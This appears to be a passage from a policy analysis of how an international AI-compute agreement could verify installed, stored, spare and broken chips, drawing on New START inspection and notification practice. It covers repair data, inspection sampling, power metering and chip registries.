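The size of the pool depends on how soon a working replacement arrives, which can be much sooner than the broken chip is repaired. Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under its warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. A user in the Nvidia support forum thread *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU* says that when a whole tray is replaced, Nvidia sends the new one, a technician fits it, and the faulty one goes back by prepaid parcel.

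RDP, an Indian hardware vendor, warns that a four-hour repair becomes a two-week outage when the replacement tray is held up in customs. RDP has a commercial interest in saying this, because it sells to customers who want spares stocked in India, but the problem is real for any country that imports its chips. Such a country could fairly ask for a larger spare allowance than one with Nvidia's depots nearby.

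Extra chips needed for 99% cover in a cluster of 100,000, with each fault removing one chip, come to roughly:

| Yearly removal rate | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80 | 280 | 800 |
| 9% | 200 | 800 | 2,300 |
| 24% | 510 | 2,100 | 6,100 |

The largest number is about 80 times the smallest. The size of the pool depends only on the rate multiplied by the wait, so an operator with a 3% rate and a 90-day wait needs the same pool as one with a 9% rate and a 30-day wait. Inspectors would have to check both figures, because an operator could justify a larger pool by exaggerating either one.

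### Hiding a reserve among the broken chips

An owner of 100,000 chips that removes 3% a year and waits 30 days for each replacement needs about 280 spares. If it reports a 9% removal rate, the formula allows it 800, a gain of around 520 working chips, which is hardly worth the risk of getting caught. But if it claims that the rate is 24%, that replacements take 90 days, and that every fault puts a board of eight chips out of service, the formula allows nearly 49,000 spares, or almost half the cluster. The number of chips per fault is the easiest of these claims to check, since it follows from the server model.

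The owner could also report healthy chips as dead, install replacements, and keep the originals elsewhere. This would be slower than inflating the spare pool but would probably work better, because the hidden stock would grow every year instead of staying a fixed size. Reporting that 9% of chips died each year when only 3% did would free 6,000 chips a year, or 18,000 after three years. If those were H100s running at rated speed, they could pass the training threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues in under 16 hours.

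At Natanz, inspectors confirmed each centrifuge failure before Iran could draw a replacement. The closest existing equivalent for chips is the manufacturer's return system. In the service manual for the DGX GB200, NVIDIA (2025) tells customers to get a return number for any part that needs repair and to install only replacements that Nvidia supplies. Customers can order power supplies, power supply management modules and cache drives and install them themselves, but must ask Nvidia about any other part. If the manufacturer sent each new chip only in exchange for an old one with a matching serial number, the owner's total could not grow.

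That is more than the manual requires. The manual requires a failed power supply to be sent back only "if requested", so an agreement would have to make the return of chips compulsory. This arrangement would also depend on the manufacturer's honesty. Nvidia has little reason to help a foreign government hide chips, but a Chinese manufacturer might not be free to refuse if its own government asked for that help.

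Inspectors could also test a sample of the chips that an owner calls broken. NVIDIA's manual includes a stress test of the GPUs, processors, memory and storage that takes about 20 minutes. If nearly all the sampled chips passed, the owner would have trouble explaining why it had called them broken. A single pass would prove little, because some faults appear only occasionally, and ByteDance needed days to find its two defective machines. A chip can also be too slow for a large training job but still run a small model well. The parties would do better to count such a chip as a working spare than to argue about whether it is broken.

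If the owner scraps chips instead of returning them, inspectors need to see the processor itself destroyed, not just its circuit board. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review outlet, found independent shops in China that salvage valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. A salvaged processor can be mounted on another board, so the destruction certificate has to name the processor and its memory.

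Comparing operators' failure rates would catch only crude lies. If failures varied only by chance, a cluster with 3,000 expected removals a year should stay within about 130 of that number in roughly 99% of years, and a report of 4,000 would stand out. But clusters differ by far more than chance would produce even when nobody cheats, as Meta's two logs suggest, so an unusual failure rate could justify a visit but not prove cheating.

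### Repairing banned chips in China

Owners of restricted Nvidia chips in China can't use the return system. The United States banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products there. Independent workshops repair the chips instead. BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies offered this service, citing two of them in Shenzhen. One said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, and the other up to 200.

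The two companies asked not to be named, and they have a reason to exaggerate how busy they are. Still, one had advertised its premises on social media, Gamers Nexus found similar shops on its own trip, and the prices are plausible. The larger company charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, less than a tenth of the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, so an owner would have most faulty chips repaired. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", which is hard to reconcile with a repair trade of this size.

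At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. If 9% of installed chips are removed each year, that many repairs would imply about 93,000 installed chips, close to the low end of the 100,000 to 1 million that Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought in. But people in the Chinese industry said a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. That implies 20% to 50% need repair each year, in which case the installed total would be only 17,000 to 42,000. Repairs also include work on fans and circuit boards, so not every repair means a processor failed. The repair trade confirms that many banned chips are in use in China, but the number of repairs is a poor guide to how many.

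High failure rates would also require more spares. If 20% to 50% of chips failed each year and each repair took 30 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need between 1,700 and 4,300 spares. Owners who can't easily buy more chips also have good reason to keep broken ones for parts. Chips have remained scarce. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the black-market price of B300 racks had reached $2.8 million.

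Repair shops also need working equipment. The larger company has a test room with space for 256 servers, where it recreates its customers' data centers to check its repairs. If filled with eight-chip H100 servers, the room would hold 2,048 chips and could pass the draft's training threshold in about six days at rated speed. There is no sign that anyone has used it that way, but an agreement that exempted repair shops would exempt this room. If an agreement accepted only returns to the manufacturer as proof of failure, the shop's customers could not prove that their chips had broken.

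## How could inspectors tell installed chips from stored ones?

Any agreement that treats installed and stored chips differently gives owners a reason to misreport which are which. New START's negotiators had the same worry about missiles, so they let each country inspect the other's sites. One type of inspection covered bases with deployed weapons, and the other covered sites that held only non-deployed weapons, as well as weapons that a government said it had converted or destroyed.

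A chip agreement could copy that division, with some visits to data halls and others to warehouses and repair shops. But chips are smaller and far more numerous than missiles, so inspectors would also need satellites, power meters, seals and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips.

### New START's two types of inspection

Each country could make ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), a US State Department fact sheet. Type One inspections took place at operating bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out the procedure, which at a base with missile silos went roughly like this:

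1. A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and, within four hours, named the base it wanted to see.
2. Within an hour of that choice, the host restricted the movement of anything large enough to hold a missile.
3. The host took the team to the base within 24 hours and gave it written figures for the missiles, warheads and empty silos there.
4. The team chose one loaded silo, to count the warheads on its missile, and one silo that the host had listed as empty.
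5. Inspectors also counted the stored missiles at the base's maintenance facility and read their serial numbers.

A Type One inspection checked both deployed and non-deployed missiles. Inspectors visiting a data center would likewise need to check both installed and stored chips, because operators keep spare servers on shelves near the running ones.

Type Two inspections covered storage, repair and loading sites, test ranges and training facilities. Inspectors could search the whole site, read the serial number of nearly every missile, and confirm that canisters listed as empty were empty. They could also return to sites a government had removed from the list, to check that it was no longer using them. The equivalent for chips would be a visit to a data hall that its owner said had closed.

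Inspectors opened very few missiles. But if one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, inspectors who opened ten at random each year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them that year (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). A government that cheated this way for several years would probably be caught.

The quotas were a compromise with the people who ran the bases. Gottemoeller (2020), one of the American negotiators, explains in *The New START Verification Regime* that START I had 12 types of inspection and that bases essentially had to stop work while inspectors were there, sometimes for days. Data center operators would object to similar stoppages. At the October 2026 rental price of $6.01 per chip per hour, keeping 55,000 B200s idle for one day would cost about $7.9 million in lost revenue.

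Eighteen visits a year would also be too few for chips. If a country had 200 sites with AI chips, inspectors would reach each one about once every 11 years on average.

Inspections can also stop. The United States and Russia paused theirs in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and never resumed them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. For more than two years before Russia suspended its participation, each government reported its deployed and non-deployed weapons without on-site checks. A chip agreement that relied entirely on inspectors' visits would have the same weakness, which is one reason to add instruments that keep working when inspectors can't travel.

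### What each method reveals

| Method | Running chip | Boxed chip | Broken chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | The hall's cooling and heat, if it is large | At most a building and its deliveries | Nothing |
| Power records | Roughly how much computing the site can be doing | Nothing directly, though a low reading supports a claim that a store is idle | Nothing, once unplugged |
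| Counts with serial numbers | That the chip is there, and which one it is | The same, if someone opens the box | The same, but not whether it works |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has moved it | Whether anyone has opened the box | Whether anyone has taken it away |
| Challenges and location checks | A reply, if the chip is online and free to answer | No reply | Usually no reply |

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated satellite images and counts by serial number as highly feasible within a year. It estimated that joint monitoring of data center entrances would take up to two years, and location checks two to four. These estimates assumed strong political support, and they don't show that any of the systems exists today.

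### Looking from outside

A government can use satellites without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising because a large computing site gives off heat that is hard to mask. Commercial satellites can also show details smaller than a meter, which may be enough to identify specialized cooling units.

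Inspectors can learn little about boxed chips from either kind of image, because boxed chips need no cooling. Images are more useful for checking a building that its owner has declared to be a store or an unpowered hall. If the building gives off as much heat as a data center, inspectors have a good reason to visit.

Analysts would have trouble finding even running chips. Probably only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centers hold AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that satellite images probably could not distinguish these from the rest, but that a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could also hide a data center by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

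*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats satellite and infrared images as a supplement to stronger methods. It adds that trying to hide a data center can itself create a risk of exposure. For example, a government that built one underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and someone there could reveal the project.

New START forbade each country to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them, with exceptions such as ordinary shelters at missile bases. A chip agreement could similarly forbid owners to disguise a data hall's cooling, but it could hardly forbid them to store boxed chips indoors.

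### A power check

A power meter gives a better estimate of how many chips are running. Suppose that a 72-chip rack draws 130 kilowatts at full load, which is an assumption near the low end of the 120 to 250 kilowatts that Anton McGonnell gave for new racks. If a site has 100 megawatts for computing, then:

100,000 kW ÷ 130 kW per rack × 72 chips per rack ≈ 55,000 chips

No more than about 55,000 such chips can run there at full load. If each rack drew 250 kilowatts, the limit would be about 29,000, so inspectors would need to measure how much power the racks draw. They would also need to know whether the metered 100 megawatts included cooling and other overheads. If it did, and the site used 1.35 watts for every watt that reached the computers, the limit would fall from 55,000 to about 41,000.

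The calculation doesn't show how many chips are present. The hall might hold 80,000, and the meter would give the same reading whether 25,000 of them were switched off or all of them ran at about 70% of full power. A low reading is just as ambiguous, because chips could be idle, broken or somewhere else.

A few thousand extra chips are hard to detect in a large hall. At about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 fully loaded chips draw about 90 megawatts. If inspectors can account for the hall's power draw only to within 10%, another 5,000 chips could be running undetected.

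Baker and colleagues propose sensors closer to the chips. Inspectors would compare the readings with the work an owner had reported, looking for jobs that ran suspiciously slowly or used more electricity than they should. One sensor per rack would be less precise but much cheaper than one per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Some methods for interpreting the readings still need research.

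Running chips are far easier to detect with a meter at a storage site, where the expected reading is close to zero. If lights, doors and climate control use 50 kilowatts, a single running rack would raise the total to 180. The owner could bypass the meter with a generator or a second cable, so inspectors would have to look for other power supplies during visits. Wasil and colleagues mention putting a data center inside a power plant as a more ambitious way to hide its electricity use.

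### Opening a sample of boxes

To check a declared store, inspectors can choose boxes at random and compare the serial numbers inside with the owner's list. If a share p of the boxes is empty and inspectors open n of them, the chance of finding at least one empty box is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the boxes in a store are empty, inspectors who open 300 at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding at least one empty box. This holds for a store of almost any size, but the number of missing chips grows with the store. If 1% of the boxes are empty, that is 100 boxes in a store of 10,000 but 10,000 in a store of a million, and the chips missing from those 10,000 would be enough for a substantial cluster. To have the same chance of finding an empty box when only 100 in a million are empty, inspectors would have to open about 30,000.

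The inspectors must choose which boxes to open, and only after the owner has committed to a list. An owner who knew which 300 boxes the team would open could fill only those. Under New START, the visiting team picked the missile to inspect, and the restriction on movement prevented the host from rearranging anything first.

A careful cheater would put a dead or obsolete chip in the box rather than leave it empty, perhaps with a copied label, so inspectors would need to power up some of the chips they found. Nvidia's 20-minute stress test would work for this, as it would for chips reported as broken. Testing 300 machines would take 100 hours on one test bench or 20 hours on five, and the latter would fit within the 24 hours New START allowed for a visit to a storage site. If 1% of the machines were fakes and the team had time to test only 30, its chance of finding at least one fake would drop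 to 26%.

Counting installed chips is more disruptive than counting stored ones. The owner's software can report a running chip's serial number, but then the inspector has to trust that software. To read the label, a technician may need to pull out the tray. Checking 300 trays with four chips each would interrupt 1,200 chips, about 2% of a 55,000-chip hall, and could stop a training job that uses many more chips.

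### Seals and cameras

If inspectors put a tamper-evident seal on each box after the first count, the next team can check the seals and open only a few boxes instead of recounting everything. Inspectors could also seal the power connectors of a rack that is waiting for electricity, so that nobody could start it without leaving a trace. A damaged seal shows that something happened to the box, but it doesn't prove cheating, because a forklift driver could have broken the seal by accident.

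Seals would suit storage sites better than data halls. If operators remove 9% of chips a year, a hall with 100,000 will have about 25 removals a day, and an inspector can't come to replace a seal each time. Cameras and controlled exits interfere less with this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors would probably install their own cameras, pointed at the chips. It also suggests that data centers' existing fences and cameras may be good enough for monitoring entrances if both sides can watch.

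Baker and colleagues class data center cameras as supplementary too. They would use cameras alongside random checks of a chip's location and owner, from its manufacture to its destruction. A camera can show a technician carrying out a server, but someone still has to find out where the server went.

### Asking the chip

Inspectors could also get evidence from the chips themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

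As with location pings, a missing reply is ambiguous when owners may also store chips, so the challenge works only for chips that the owner has declared online and available. A reply from a chip on the stored list would prove the list wrong, but an owner hiding a running chip would be unlikely to let it reply.

Challenges would be more useful during a visit to a storage site. If each chip held a secret key that nobody could copy, inspectors could plug in a sample of chips and confirm that each was the one on the list. If the chips also kept a reliable log of their work, inspectors could see whether any in the sample had run since the last inspection. That would expose an owner who took chips out to use them between visits and returned them before the next one.

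Today's chips probably aren't secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues expect the security features in the current and next generations to be too weak against a determined government with the chips in its own buildings. They cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security component with a laptop in 2020. If a security flaw were in the hardware, replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

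An alternative is to enclose each chip or server in a tamper-proof case with a small, secure processor that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that it would take one to two years to develop such a device for location checks, and about another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips. Stored chips would be the easiest to fit because doing so wouldn't interrupt any work.

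The most ambitious version would make a chip stop working unless a regulator periodically renewed its license. A stored chip's license would lapse, and its owner would need a new license before installing the chip, so hidden stocks would be nearly useless. But whoever issued the licenses could switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also discuss a milder design in which a government licenses its own chips and the other side can see each license but can't veto it.

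### Running chips declared as stored

Suppose a company declares 50,000 chips in a data hall and 20,000 in a warehouse, but 2,000 of the chips declared as stored are actually running in the hall. The false declaration would leave evidence at both sites.

A tenth of the boxes at the warehouse have no chip in them. Inspectors who open 29 boxes at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty box. If the owner has filled those boxes with convincing fakes, inspectors can check the hall. Almost 4% of the 52,000 chips there have serial numbers from the warehouse list, so checking 77 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

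The power meter would be less useful here. The extra 2,000 chips draw about 3.6 megawatts, or 4% of what the hall should use, which is too little to stand out. If the company ran the chips inside the warehouse instead, the same 3.6 megawatts would be obvious.

The company might try to put the chips back before the inspectors arrived. New START's one-hour limit on movements would make that difficult, since 2,000 chips fill about 28 racks. Cameras at the hall's exits would also make it riskier. Inspectors can therefore catch this kind of false declaration fairly easily with existing methods, provided that they can enter both buildings.

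### Stored chips that nobody declared

If the company kept another 20,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse, satellites, meters and challenges would all miss them. Sampling the declared store wouldn't reveal them either, because inspectors choose boxes from the owner's list, which omits the hidden ones. Even if inspectors opened every declared box, they could find that each one was correct.

Inspectors need a list of chips that the owners didn't write, and the natural choice is the factories' record of every chip they have made. Inspectors would choose chips at random from that record and ask the owners to produce them. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips (about 200,000) were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Detecting a hidden stock of 20,000 with the same confidence would take a sample of about 3,000.

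For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose checks that follow chips from factory to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips.

One missing chip wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. If honest mistakes affected 0.5% of records, a sample of 300 would turn up one or two missing chips even if there were no hidden warehouse. Inspectors would have to check whether the missing chips clustered around one owner, model or shipment.

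Chips sold before the record began are a bigger problem. About 22% of the world's chips have no known owner in public data, so a sample of 300 would include about 67 that nobody could immediately trace to an owner. Inspectors couldn't tell which of those came from a hidden stock. Manufacturers' sales records should reduce the number of untraced chips, but would help less with smuggled ones.

Imports and payments can also provide evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for AI chip imports that far exceed what a country's known facilities need, and for unusual payments to chipmakers. A government could respond by making its own chips or buying them through shell companies.

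Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work, which need little new technology. These methods work better when more people know the secret. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and any of them might have noticed if the training run had been illegal. A warehouse of crated chips needs only a few guards and a forklift driver, so these methods are probably much weaker against hidden stores than against hidden clusters.

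Some hidden stores of chips might be inside declared buildings. The IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting them during construction, to make sure there are no secret rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers.

Once the owner installs the hidden chips, their heat and power use may reveal them, but perhaps too late. At rated speed, 40,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven hours. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them about a month, which gives satellites and intelligence agencies a more realistic chance of detecting them. Failing to find the chips in storage therefore matters less if the threshold for dangerous training is higher.

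### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

An owner has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of a data hall, since they might steal a model, learn who the customers are, or plant a listening device. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future agreements may have to cover it. The paper calls the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

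New START's inspectors had to count warheads without learning how they worked. Gottemoeller says the solution was to let the host drape covers over the objects on top of a missile. The two sides argued over how soft the covers should be, because a stiff one might hide an extra warhead. Inspectors could test a suspicious object with a radiation detector. Both sides had checked the detector to make sure it would show that the object wasn't nuclear and reveal nothing else. Only the host could take photographs.

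Checking whether a chip is installed should be less intrusive than checking what it computes, because an inspector can read serial numbers without seeing any code. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, although an enemy might use a list of sites to choose targets. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk.

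Warehouse visits should be the easiest to accept. They reveal the number and models of chips a company has, information competitors would like, but the boxes contain no customer data. Metering power in a running hall is more intrusive, because detailed readings can show what kind of work the chips are doing. Hourly averages would reveal much less and would still be enough to calculate how many chips can be running.

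Owners would also worry about what else a foreign sensor might record. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple sensor design, inspect its plans, and take apart a random sample. The owner could keep the sensors off the internet and limit how much data left the building. If inspectors needed to analyze sensitive readings, they could use a small "trusted cluster", where the inspecting side would secure the computers and the owner would control what information left. Escorts would accompany human inspectors throughout, as they did under New START.

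Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify detailed rules about the computing inside data centers, but that five years of serious effort could make this possible. A rule about where chips are and whether they have power would require less verification, so it could probably start sooner.

Military sites would remain difficult to inspect. New START let a government temporarily exempt a base from inspection in exceptional circumstances, such as while it was supporting a military operation, and both sides agreed that this should be rare. A data center could support military operations every day, so its owner could keep claiming the exemption. Negotiators would need to limit how long an exemption lasted or how many chips a country could keep at exempt sites.

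## How would movements between categories be reported?

An inspector who counts 7,272 chips in a data hall learns little without knowing how many the owner says should be there. New START kept declared counts current through a shared database, which each country updated by notifying the other whenever a missile, launcher or bomber changed status or site. A similar database could cover chips, but chips break so often that ten million of them could produce more status changes in a week than the number of notices the two countries sent under the treaty in twelve years.

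### New START's notices

New START's reporting rules are in Part Four of its Protocol, which the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains. Each country had 45 days after the treaty took effect to provide full data on its forces and sites. It then sent a complete update within 30 days of the end of each six-month period.

Between updates, a country had five days to report most changes, including a missile's removal from its silo. The two governments sent these reports through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication offices in Washington and Moscow.

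Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, so a notice could show which one had moved. The official form, which the US Department of Defense has published, asked for:

- the type of item and its identifier;
- the name and coordinates of the place, and the particular launcher if there was one;
- whether the item was now deployed or non-deployed;
- the change in the number of items, and the new total;
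- the date of the change, and the reason if necessary;
- the number of any earlier notice about the same event.

Moving a stored missile between sites changed the count at both, so the country moving it notified the other of its departure and arrival. The *New START Treaty* limited each journey to 30 days. Without that limit, a government could have kept missiles in transit indefinitely, and no site's total would have included them.

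Under New START, most notices came after the movement, but a country had to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fueled missile left its factory. The warning gave the other country time to point a satellite at the factory gate and confirm the departure.

New START also didn't require a database update for every temporary move. A bomber's visit to another location required notice only if it lasted more than 24 hours. A Russian missile sent to the test range in Kazakhstan remained listed at the site it had left. An agreement on chips could likewise require no report for a server removed for a few hours of repair.

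The five-day rule exempted changes in the number of warheads, which countries reported only in the six-month updates. If a crew added warheads to a missile just after one period ended, the other government might not learn of it for seven months. If the crew removed them before the next period ended, no routine report would show the change. Inspectors might still catch it, because the host had to give them current warhead figures for any base they visited.

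The exemption is a useful precedent for chips. One of the treaty's three main limits covered warheads, yet the negotiators accepted periodic totals for them, backed by inspections. An agreement could treat routine chip repairs the same way.

### Twelve years of messages

By 1 February 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to a State Department figure quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). TASS gave 25,311 for the same date. Either figure averages about six a day for the two countries combined. Only some of these notifications reported changes of status, because the State Department listed 43 types, including notices about inspections and missile tests.

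That total is close to final, because Russia stopped sending the treaty's notifications on 28 February 2023 and the United States suspended its own day-to-day notices in June. The US State Department (2023) said it was still announcing missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from the 1980s. It also said most of the treaty's notifications were meant to help each country check the other's compliance, especially when combined with inspections.

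Russia also stopped reporting conversions and eliminations, according to the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). The last full American record of Russia's forces was therefore about three years old when the treaty expired. Missiles stay in service for decades, so much of that record was probably still right. A chip registry would go out of date faster. If operators replaced 9% of their chips each year, about a quarter of the entries for installed chips would be wrong after three years (1 − 0.91<sup>3</sup>), even if nobody built or closed a data center.

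### What a chip registry would need to record

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central registry, possibly run by a new international body. It would record each high-performance chip's serial number, past and present owners, location and declared purpose, starting at manufacture. Belfield proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers, and thinks they are fully capable of tracking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a chip registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material.

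These registries would be better at recording sales than installations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes logging transfers "across organizations or borders", but a company moving its own racks from a warehouse to a data hall may cross neither. A change in the location entry might reveal that move, but it would not show that a rack already in an unpowered hall had started running, because its owner and address would stay the same. A registry that separates installed from stored chips therefore needs an entry for status, with the date it last changed.

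Filling the registry for the first time would be harder than keeping it current. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests locating chips at a starting date, for instance through owners' reports and inspections, and monitoring them from then on. New START's 45 days would probably be too short to locate them, because more than a fifth of the world's leading AI chips have no publicly known owner. When New START began, the United States and Russia had already exchanged similar data under START I.

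### A rack leaves the warehouse

Suppose a company moves one 72-chip rack from declared storage to a running data hall. The report below adapts New START's form to this move, with invented names and numbers.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Notice number | 27-0418 |
| Earlier notice | 27-0391, departure from the warehouse on 4 March 2027 |
| Item | One GB300 rack with 18 trays and 72 chips |
| Serial numbers | The rack's, with an attached list for the trays and chips |
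| Owner | Company A |
| Operator of the hall | Company B |
| Moved from | Warehouse 6: 2,160 chips before, 2,088 after |
| Moved to | Hall 2, row 14: 7,200 chips before, 7,272 after |
| Change of status | Stored to installed |
| Date connected | 9 March 2027 |
| Reason | Space and power became available |

The totals let an inspector at either building check the report against a count. They also reveal some mistakes without a visit. If the warehouse's total fell by 72 but the hall's rose by only 68, someone would have to account for the missing tray of four chips.

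The rack spent up to five days between its two addresses, and it would count as stored until someone connected it. New START's 30-day limit on journeys would be generous for chips. If 250,000 new chips left the factories each month, as Nvidia's Blackwells did in 2025, a full month's production could lawfully be in transit at once. A seven-day limit would reduce that to about 58,000 chips. Chips held up in customs would need longer, but the customs office could confirm the delay.

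New START's five-day deadline for reporting a change could be too long for a large move. Within those five days, about 2,300 H100s running at their rated speed could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft would require 14 days' notice before a planned transfer, which would give inspectors time to count the racks as they left. But if the same rule applied to replacing a single failed chip, its slot would stay empty for two weeks.

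### A chip fails

Now suppose that one H100 fails in a cluster of 100,000 and a technician replaces it the same day. The operator has 60 working spares, and 740 other chips are already away for repair. New START's form had room for several changes in one notice, so the failure and the replacement can share a report:

| Entry | Failed chip | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One H100, serial number ending 7731 | One H100, serial number ending 2046 |
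| Place | Hall 1, server 4112, position 3 | The same position |
| Change of status | Installed to in repair | Spare to installed |
| Totals afterward | 741 in repair | 59 spares and 100,000 installed |
| Date | 12 March 2027 | 12 March 2027 |
| Reason | Repeated memory errors | Replaces the chip ending 7731 |
| Proof | Manufacturer's return number | Entry in the declared spare pool |

If a spare is installed the same day a chip is removed for repair, the installed total doesn't change, so only the serial numbers show the swap. When the repaired chip comes back, the notice of its return would cite the notice of its removal. If several months passed without a return notice, the registry could automatically send a query about the chip's location.

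Some chips will never return to service. New START treated a weapon as eliminated if it was accidentally lost or disabled beyond repair, and "beyond repair" included cases where the cost made repair impractical. A cost test would be risky for chips because the owner would estimate the cost, and a workshop in Shenzhen might find the repair worthwhile. It would be safer to keep a broken chip in the registry until someone certified its destruction.

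### Five thousand changes a day

The number of repair reports depends mainly on how often technicians remove chips. If they removed 9% a year, the rate implied by Meta's Llama 3 log, 100,000 installed chips would have about 25 removals a day. Each removal also requires a replacement, so about 50 chips would change status each day. At the same rate, ten million chips would produce about 5,000 changes a day and exceed New START's twelve-year total of 25,449 notifications in just over five days.

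The comparison is slightly unfair, because the treaty's total is a count of messages, and one message could cover several changes. If each failed chip shared a report with its replacement, ten million chips would generate about 2,500 reports a day, exceeding the treaty's total in ten days. The true removal rate may also be lower. At 3% a year, there would be about 1,600 changes a day. But if every fault required removing a board of eight chips, the 9% rate would produce about 40,000 changes a day.

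New START's forms could not handle 5,000 notices a day. Each country numbered its notices from 01 to 9999 and started again every year, so at that rate it would use up a year's numbers in two days.

A computer could easily handle 5,000 changes a day. At a kilobyte each, they would total five megabytes, about the size of a photograph. Correcting mistakes would take more work. New START let a country that received an unclear notice ask for an explanation. If 0.5% of the changes had a wrong serial number or date, the parties would have 25 queries to settle each day, four times the number of notices sent daily under the treaty. Scanners would prevent many of these errors, and software could reject a report whose totals did not add up, but people would have to resolve the rest.

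New chips add to the number of movements to report. At 250,000 new chips a month, about 8,200 would go from stored to installed each day, more than the number that change status because of repairs. Most new chips arrive in complete racks, though, so they are much easier to report in groups.

### By chip, by rack or by net change

An agreement could require a report for every chip, for every rack, or only when a site's total changes by more than a set amount. The table shows estimates of the daily number of reports for ten million installed chips, with 9% removed each year and 250,000 new chips arriving each month in 72-chip racks. The last row uses a threshold of 1,000 chips.

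| Unit of reporting | Repairs | New installations | Movement it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 5,000 | 8,200 | Only what the owner misreports |
| Each rack | About 2,500 | About 115 | Chips taken out of a rack that stays in place |
| Net change above 1,000 chips | Almost none | About 8 at most | Equal numbers of chips moving in and out, and small transfers |

Reporting by rack saves much work on deliveries but very little on repairs, because most failures on a given day happen in different racks, and each of those racks would still need a report that something inside it had changed. If the agreement dropped that requirement and counted only whole racks, an owner could remove one four-chip tray from each of 1,000 racks and gather 4,000 chips elsewhere without changing the number of racks.

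Reporting only net changes requires the fewest reports. In a well-run data hall, replacements roughly equal removals, so the number of installed chips might stay within the reporting threshold for months. But this method would miss an owner who kept working chips after reporting them as failed. The owner of a hall with 100,000 chips could replace 9,000 a year this way without ever reporting a net change. The method would also miss swaps for faster chips, unless the threshold also covered computing capacity.

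Small transfers could add up. If 100 sites each sent away 900 chips, none would reach the threshold, but together they would have moved 90,000. If the threshold applied to each shipment or each week, an owner could also move many chips from a single site in small batches. Measuring the change from the site's last reported total would prevent that. A second threshold for each owner's combined sites would help with transfers spread over many sites.

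Large moves and repairs probably need different rules. For a large move, the parties could require advance notice of each rack, with a list of the chips inside. For repairs, the operator could record each change on the day it happened and send a list of the changes once a month. With 100,000 chips, a monthly list would have about 1,500 changes, half of them removals. The other parties would learn of a removal up to a month late, but they would still learn the chip's serial number.

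A monthly list of changes reveals more than a monthly inventory. If a chip left the hall on the 3rd and returned on the 28th, inventories taken on the first of that month and the first of the next would both show it in place. The list would show both movements, unless the operator had falsified it. New START's six-month warhead figures could also miss changes that were reversed between reports.

### Who sends the report

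Under New START, governments reported on their own weapons. Most AI chips belong to companies, so a government would be passing on information it got from them.

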